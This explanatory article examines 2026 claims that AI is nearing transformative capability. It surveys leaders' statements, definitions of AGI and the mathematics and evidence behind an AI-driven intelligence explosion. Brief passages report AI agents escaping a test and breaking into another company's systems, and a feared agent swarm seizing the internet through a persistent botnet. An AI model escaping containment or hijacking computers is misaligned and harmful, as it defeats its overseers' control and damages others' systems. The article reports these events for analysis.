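# Claims that AI is in its final phase before transformative capabilities, and how they have been tested

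## What it means to say that AI is in its final phase

A final-phase claim is a claim that artificial intelligence (AI) has entered the last stage of development before transformative capabilities. These capabilities belong to systems that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or that could take over AI research from people. Most people who make such claims expect the stage to last between a few months and a few years. Company leaders, researchers and forecasters all made them during 2026. Many computer scientists and economists disagree. Some expect the same capabilities to take decades, while others accept that they may come soon but doubt that much will change quickly as a result.

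A government that expects AI to match its best scientists by 2028 needs to act differently this year from one that expects gradual change into the 2040s. But most claims that AI is in its final phase are made in interviews, press briefings and essays, where nobody has to say exactly what AI is about to be able to do.

### The statements of 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was surprised how few people recognised "how close we are to the end of the exponential". In the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described models progressing from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a university student, then to PhD and professional work, and beyond that in coding. He did not formally define the "end", but as he described it,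 it is the point where models reach the top of the human range. He also said that longer and larger training runs were still producing gains, so he was not predicting that progress would soon level off.

Amodei calls the end point a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI with the intellect of a Nobel Prize winner or better that can use any computer interface a human worker uses. He put the chance of getting there within ten years at 90%. He split the remaining 10% evenly between shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and doubt about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years.

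Only Amodei's hunch is a final-phase claim. Someone could accept his 90% estimate and still expect a human-like agent around 2035, roughly the alternative Patel put to him. Amodei was also firm that the country of geniuses did not yet exist, saying that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

Seven months later, on 3 September 2026, the rival company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that does most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

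OpenAI's charter sets a fairly demanding standard for AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's launch materials did not formally assert that Astra had met it (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Brockman's claim is therefore close to untestable as it stands. It also fails the informal test that Amodei offered in February, though Amodei's standard was much higher than the charter's.

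Astra's test results did not settle the matter either. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives an AI agent an unfamiliar game without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning after every move. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Business Standard reported that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, did not regard even the higher score as proof of AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

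Over the next ten days, three current and former Anthropic employees gave warnings about AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible developer, Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. CBS News reported both warnings in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Then Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially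 every cognitive task. The Los Angeles Times quoted him in *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In February he had estimated the speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, about as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one of the few final-phase statements with an approximate deadline, between March and September 2027. But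 it concerns what a swarm could do, so a year without such an attack would not refute it.

Altman replied that he agreed about the need "to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. President Donald Trump disagreed, calling the alarm a "hoax" and saying a slowdown would benefit only China, NDTV reported. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a pause and argued that more powerful systems are essential to the technology's progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should set its own pace, since liability for harm already gives it a reason to be careful.

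Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg were arguing mainly about danger and policy. Someone can believe powerful AI is very near and still oppose a slowdown, and Huang's position is consistent with that belief. Others do dispute that it is near. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match humans comprehensively. He said one sign to watch for is AI that learns independently and then acts on what it has learned.

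The claims may also be salesmanship. Some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock market listings that could value each of them above $1 trillion. Saying that it is about to build the most important technology in history could raise a company's share price. The resignations are harder to explain this way, because Coxon and Benton gave up jobs at a company that was about to list. That is decent evidence that they believed what they said, but much weaker evidence that they were right, since sincere people with inside knowledge can share a mistake with their colleagues.

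By November, Amodei wrote of "this most treacherous stretch of the journey", with AI surpassing humans "in domain after domain". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Crunch time and the endgame

Both the idea of a last stage and the vocabulary for it are older than these statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, described the present as crunch time for the whole human species, like the last hour of study before an exam. In 2021 another writer in the same circle introduced "final crunch time" for the last few months to few years before transformative AI, as opposed to the century as a whole. He later regretted the term because readers kept dropping the word "final", and he considered switching to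 "the AI endgame". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still uses the older phrase in the title of his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), published there, he argued that developers need to stop and that slowing down would not be enough.

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came closer to defining the stages. In his scheme, the early game was the period before AI attracted mainstream interest, and it had ended within the previous year. In the midgame, which followed, there is mainstream interest but AGI is not imminent. The endgame begins once AI developers believe that the models they are working on will very soon transform the world and could pose a risk of AI taking over. To plan his own life, he assumed four more years of midgame, which was shorter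 than his median estimate, followed by about three years of endgame.

His criterion is based on what companies believe they are doing. By that standard, the endgame had arguably begun by September 2026, somewhat before his planning date. But companies could hold this belief for years and be wrong, so the start of the endgame in his sense does not show that transformative AI is close.

Under this definition, a name for the last stage is useful because different work makes sense in it than in earlier stages. Shlegeris thought that research in the midgame was largely practice, and that there was time to look for new ways of making AI safe. In the endgame, he would no longer count on having that time and would mostly apply techniques that already looked usable.

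A steep rise in AI activity is not by itself evidence of a final phase. If some measure of activity doubles every year, each year's activity exceeds the total of all previous years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 is 15, and the next term is 16). Anyone living through exponential growth will therefore feel that the big transition is happening now, whatever the date. The claim that AI is in its final phase also needs either a fixed level that the curve is about to cross or a change in the process that produces the curve.

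### Four assertions in one

Taken apart, a final-phase claim usually contains four assertions, and each can be true or false without the others.

- A threshold: there is some level of capability that matters more than the levels around it, and AI has not quite reached it, or has only just done so.
- A date: AI will get there within months or a few years.
- A mechanism: something will carry AI over the remaining distance. In 2026 the usual candidate was AI's growing part in its own development, though others trust mainly in more computing power and data.
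- A difference in kind: this stage, or what follows it, breaks with the pattern of earlier progress, so that experience of earlier AI systems and earlier technologies is a poor guide.

Some people accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Amodei is cautious about the last one. He told Patel that he expected a "soft takeoff" along smooth but steep exponentials, which leaves little room for a sudden jump. He considers the period special because of what lies at the end of the curve. Someone could also accept that AI speeds up AI research and still put the threshold decades away, if each further step gets harder as fast as AI's help improves. A predicted date may also turn out right even if the mechanism behind the prediction was wrong.

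This matters for testing because people often use evidence for one part of the claim to support another. Astra's benchmark scores are relevant to the threshold, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI research is now speeding itself up.

### What the threshold might be

Speakers choose among several thresholds, often without saying which. These are the main ones:

| Term | What has to be true |
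|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI does most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary. |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Surveys of researchers use this term. |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is also a survey term. |
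| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same with little human help. |

The most useful guide to these terms is *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from RAND, an American research organisation. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cover the main definitions and forecasting methods as they stood at the start of the year. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, with humans directing and checking the work. The review predates the events of September, but this hardly affects its account of the concepts.

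Even a careful review defines HLMI inconsistently. Its summary describes HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, while its chapter on definitions describes it as machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical human. A machine that matched the typical accountant, nurse and lawyer would meet the second, much lower standard but might be nowhere near the first.

A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human experts, rather than ordinary practitioners, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weak spots. A system could be brilliant at mathematics and still fall short on that measure. Transformative AI is defined by its results rather than its cognitive ability,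 and forecasters often translate it into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

"Recursive self-improvement" can refer to a process or to its finished state. When Amodei wrote in September that it was "starting to happen", he meant that AI was contributing more and more to building its successors. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. Both usages can be right at once, and Amodei's proposal in November to limit "full" recursive self-improvement shows that he also distinguishes between them. A reader who misses the distinction will misread his September essay as reporting that AI research was already automated.

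### Capability, deployment and social transformation

Even if everyone agreed on a single definition, forecasts could still differ by decades, because "when will it arrive?" can refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with the required abilities first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is social transformation, which begins when the effects appear at scale in productivity, employment or national security.

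A new technology can take a long time to affect the economy. American factories began using electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. However, software spreads through the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A very capable AI might also help people adopt it. The history of electricity is therefore a reason to expect some delay with AI, but a poor guide to its length.

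Quite a few public disagreements about AI timelines arise because computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast transformation. Two people might both expect some company to have a system at the level of AGI in 2030, and both expect firms, regulators and workers to need fifteen years to reorganise around it. If one is asked when AGI will arrive and says 2030, and the other is asked when AI will have a major effect on the labour market and says 2045, they will look like an enthusiast and a sceptic despite agreeing. The wording of a question can also lead to different dates within one group. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

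Amodei separates the stages. He told Patel that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow the country of geniuses by a year or two, or conceivably by five, and he gave that lag as his reason for buying less computing power than his predicted date might seem to justify. Flat productivity figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether his February claim was right, though they would count heavily against a claim that the transformation was already under way.

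Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three substantive disagreements. The first is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI, or whether it needs new ideas. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, holds that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and in 2024 he expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. The second disagreement is about how fast the economy can make use of what AI can do. The third is about how quickly capabilities would rise once AI does much of the research, with estimates ranging from weeks to more than a decade.

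### The evidence that bears on each part

Evidence about the threshold comes from benchmarks, measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and trials on real work. Sarma and colleagues would look most closely at models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and at whether their gains carry over to unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps. Higher scores on familiar tests would not help decide which side is right, because both sides expect them.

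Evidence about when AGI might arrive comes from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, extrapolated trends, quantitative models and estimates of how long the supply of computing power can keep growing. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. The nearest substitutes are the accuracy of shorter-term forecasts that have already come due and the history of predictions in earlier decades that human-level AI was close.

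Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development requires measuring, inside AI companies, both how much of the research AI does and how much faster progress is as a result. AI's share of the research can grow without progress getting faster, because a company might need more automation just to maintain its pace if new advances are getting harder to find. The companies also hold the best data, and their researchers have reasons to emphasize how much AI contributes.

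Whether the stage differs in kind is the hardest part of the claim to test while the stage is under way. Employment, productivity and growth figures are relevant evidence, as are the prices investors pay. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the absence of large economic effects is equally consistent with two explanations. AI may be spreading slowly, as most technologies have, or it may be in the early years of what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which firms spend heavily on reorganising well before the gains appear in the statistics.

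## The argument that AI will speed up its own development

Most final-phase claims of 2026 rely on a mechanism that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Even Interconnects' sceptical essay *State of play of AI progress* treats the idea as a natural thought experiment, since it only involves imagining what happens if progress continues.

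Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get much more than 20% better than the first. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, compared with how much harder the next one is, and Good's argument leaves this open.

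Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the argument in its current form. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument has three premises:

- AI can do AI research.
- More research effort produces better AI.
- The gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

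Proponents focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI, because a company can use better software in the next round of research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The question is therefore usually whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of computers.

### From one brilliant machine to millions of competent ones

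I. J. Good imagined a machine more intelligent than any person. The current argument can start from AI that is only as capable as a professional researcher, because a company could run a huge number of copies of it.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run with its computing power, which is enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity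 for research, leaving none for customers.

The first premise is already partly true. An automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an explosion, but are probably getting close.

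The argument for the second premise is a thought experiment. If a company had a tenth as many researchers, or if they all worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically. This intuition is reasonable but hard to check against history, because the number of researchers and the supply of computing power have grown together.

### The growth equation

The third premise is where the mathematics comes in. Let S be the level of software, measured so that when S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Let Y be cumulative research effort, the total amount of research done so far (200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people do). Then r is the number of times S doubles when Y doubles once. In suitable units:

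S = Y^r

Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. The amount of research done each year is then proportional to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same machines:

dY/dt ∝ S

Combining the two gives the growth rate of software:

(1/S) × dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth gets faster as software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth stays at a constant rate. If r is below 1, each improvement buys less than the next one costs, and growth slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, which is about 0.71 times for r = 2 and 1.35 times for r = 0.7. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months:

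| r | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 119 months |

With r = 2, the doublings get short so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. Software cannot become infinitely good, so the equation must fail at some point. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth they describe here. With r = 0.7, software still becomes 32 times better in ten years without any additional computers or human researchers.

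Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, so doubling their number may not double the pace. Models represent this with a second parameter, λ. Each doubling then takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table above assumes λ = 1. A lower value leaves the threshold at r = 1 but makes any explosion more gradual. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses typical values that amount to λ = 0.3 after allowing for the computing power that experiments need. With r = 2, each doubling would then take 0.90 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71.

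Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI did all the research and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and use an r of about 1.4. They also use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the workforce would more than double the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not allow λ to exceed 1. With the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1, and about six years if λ is 0.3, the value Davidson and Houlden use. So two people can agree that r is above 1 and still disagree about whether progress will speed up enough to count as an explosion.

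### Whether the gains outrun the difficulty of new ideas

In many fields, ideas get harder to find. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate, because earlier researchers made the easiest gains. AI researchers have also made some of the easy gains in their field, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

This objection is already inside r, so the reply to it has to be an estimate of r. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, took up the problem in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and its researchers used computer chess as one of their cases. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared progress in several areas of AI with the number of people publishing papers in them. These are the main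 published figures, most of them as Tadepalli collects them:

| Source | What it measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

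Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and all but one of the ranges include 1. An earlier Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 without a central figure. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

Tadepalli's figure for r is the easiest to reconstruct. Models became about 2.5 times more efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the research staff of leading companies grew about 2.4 times a year. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and r is their ratio. A small error in either rate would move r across the threshold, and estimates of the efficiency rate differ by a factor of ten between sources.

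Davidson and Houlden's figure depends much more on judgement. They begin with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7, because researchers could no longer get the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2, because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits. Each step is defensible, but the final figure mostly reflects their careful guesses.

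All these estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so they may credit researchers with improvements that the extra computing power produced or made possible. That would make r too high. Other errors work in the opposite direction, since most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and capability gains may be worth more than the same amount of cheap extra labour. The evidence is compatible with an explosion but does not establish that r > 1.

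Even if r is below 1, AI could still advance very quickly for a year, because full automation would bring a one-off jump in research effort. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would make software progress 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. Combining this with their range for r and a rough guess at how far software can improve, they estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

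### Experiments need computing power

The most discussed objection is that AI research depends on experiments, which use computing power. If ten million AI systems doing research had to share the computers that thousands of human researchers use today, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

If labour and computing power are complements, so that each is of limited use without the other, research has a maximum speed however much labour it gets. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that this estimate would cap AI software progress at about six times its present speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Other economic estimates imply caps between 2 and 100 times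 the present speed.

He doubts that numbers from factories apply to an intelligence explosion. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. They measure the effect of hiring more workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Firms also learn to reorganise around a plentiful input, which automated researchers might do within weeks. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same machines.

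A sceptic can answer that small experiments reveal little about the largest models, so progress depends on how many experiments can be run at close to the frontier's size. Better algorithms do not increase this number if the frontier moves up with them. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is probably his best point, although the number of researchers was rising quickly over the same years and may have hidden the effect of this decline. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

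In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to replace the factory numbers with data from AI companies. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using much more of it per researcher, that suggests the two can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Labour can largely stand in for computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

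Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. Their second model, which counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

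The data are not enough to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, which in the second model amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The figure itself also looks doubtful, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's computing power that year went to experiments.

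Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for the rest. Extra labour alone then achieves only a third as much, which reduces r roughly threefold and puts it below 1. Chan and colleagues based their 17 months on Ho and Whitfill's figures before this reduction. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter at the corresponding step, from 4 to 3. If they had divided it by three and kept their later steps the same, they would have ended with an r of about 0.5. Anyone confident about an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs a good reason to prefer the smaller reduction, and so far nobody has the data to provide one.

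### The slowest step

Even with unlimited computing power, AI research would include some work that AI cannot yet do. If AI makes half of the work instantaneous and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job at most doubles in speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Automating 90% of the work speeds up the whole job at most tenfold, and automating 99% at most a hundredfold.

The usual reply is that the unautomated share of tasks would shrink over time. If it keeps shrinking fast enough, the limit keeps rising and may never stop the acceleration. The limit is also higher if researchers can partly make up for a slow step by doing more of something else. With half of the tasks automated, the moderate value Tadepalli uses for this flexibility would allow research to speed up about sixfold instead of twofold.

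His model separates two things that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

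No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Using the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans.

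On this basis, the return is 3.45 for capability, well above the required threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, barely above it. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%.

Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. One reason is that his model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the objection about experiments. The result for capability also depends on METR's tasks having the same mix of lengths as real AI research. If much of that research consists of projects that take years, AI would take over the remaining work more slowly than he estimates.

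Some steps in AI development are slow no matter who performs them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company could reduce the delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level with less training. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much this would help. Data could also slow progress. Models can learn mathematics and coding by generating their own attempts and checking whether they work, but in biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment.

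### Judgement and missing abilities

Another worry is that AI may do most of the tasks in AI research and still be poor at deciding which ones are worth doing. Good researchers seem to know which questions deserve months of work and which odd results to follow up. Training a model to do this is difficult because the feedback can take months and is hard to score.

Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard growth equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. This seems wrong, and 20 million mediocre AI researchers might likewise achieve less than the equation predicts. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer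 was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that talent matters a great deal. If so, the equation overstates what AI without judgement could do and understates the potential of AI with excellent judgement.

There is some evidence that judgement can be automated. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. But choosing between ideas already written down is probably easier than noticing a new question.

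Current methods may also lack some ability that research requires. The most common example is learning on the job. A new employee often contributes little in the first week but a lot after a year, having absorbed hundreds of small lessons about the work. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns during a project survives only in the text it can still see or in notes it can reread. Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 under the rules that erase its reasoning, which suggests how much losing that text can matter.

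One answer to the objection that models cannot learn on the job is that notes, longer memory and frequent retraining may be good enough. Another is that AI can help invent an ability it lacks, since such models can still write the code and run the experiments for a project on how to make them learn. That seems right, but if the missing piece requires a new idea that only people are likely to have, AI will speed up the work around the idea and people will still have to come up with the idea itself. The objection is mainly about when the feedback loop will start, and is not a reason to expect a slow loop once the missing ability exists.

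### Measurements that could test the premises

Sarma and colleagues consider the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. Different measurements bear on different parts of the argument:

| Measurement | What it could test |
|---|---|
| Trials that give AI systems and experienced researchers the same open-ended projects | Whether AI can do AI research, including choosing what to try |
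| Projects lasting months that an AI completes without people correcting or restarting it | Whether current methods lack an ability such as learning on the job |
| Experiments that give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power | Whether more research effort produces better AI when computing power is scarce |
| The yearly fall in the computing power that leading models need for a fixed level of performance, compared with the growth in research effort | Whether the gains outrun the growing difficulty of ideas |
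| Records of how researchers spend their time as AI takes over parts of the work | Whether the slowest unautomated step limits the total |

Ho and Whitfill propose allocating computing power at random, and they also want experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. Tadepalli would start by measuring efficiency progress. In his model, knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders otherwise cannot separate the contribution of labour from that of computing power.

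The share of AI research that AI performs is a fairly indirect test of whether AI will speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Automation on that scale would be strong evidence for the first premise, but under the strictest form of the bottleneck objection, AI research at the 50% threshold would be at most twice as fast.

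Faster progress does not show that r is above 1 either. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference. But partial automation speeds up research for a while whatever the value of r. Testing whether the process can sustain itself would mean checking whether progress keeps accelerating while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay the same, and the leading companies are expanding both as fast as they can.

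## The argument that growth in computing power must slow by about 2030

A second argument for a decisive stage starts from the fact that the leading companies cannot keep expanding this fast for long. AI has improved largely because its inputs, above all computing power, have grown several-fold every year. If that growth slows sharply around 2030, computing power may multiply by more in the few years before then than in the decades after. An unusually large share of the chance that AI reaches the threshold would then fall in those few years.

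### Tenfold steps instead of years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of this argument in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it a mistake to single out this decade for the arrival of AGI, because people too readily believe that their own time is special. If nobody knows what AGI requires, the probability should apparently be spread thinly over many decades. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty is about how much effective compute AGI needs, and only indirectly about the year.

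If the probability of transformative AI is spread over tenfold increases in effective compute, it is highest in the years when effective compute grows fastest. Aschenbrenner expected about five tenfold increases in the four years to the end of 2027 and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in ordinary computer chips, produced 1 to 1.5 per decade at its fastest.

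He thought most of this growth could happen only once. Spending a million dollars on a model used to be outrageous, and by 2030 a computing cluster might cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. After that, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy. Chips gained a lot from being redesigned for AI, but those gains end once chips are fully specialised. Algorithms improved as companies hired more of the world's limited technical talent, though he considered algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict. He concluded that the most likely time for AGI was late this decade, and that if it did not arrive within five to ten years, "it might be a long way out". This is a claim about the single most likely date, so someone could accept it and still think AGI will probably come after 2040.

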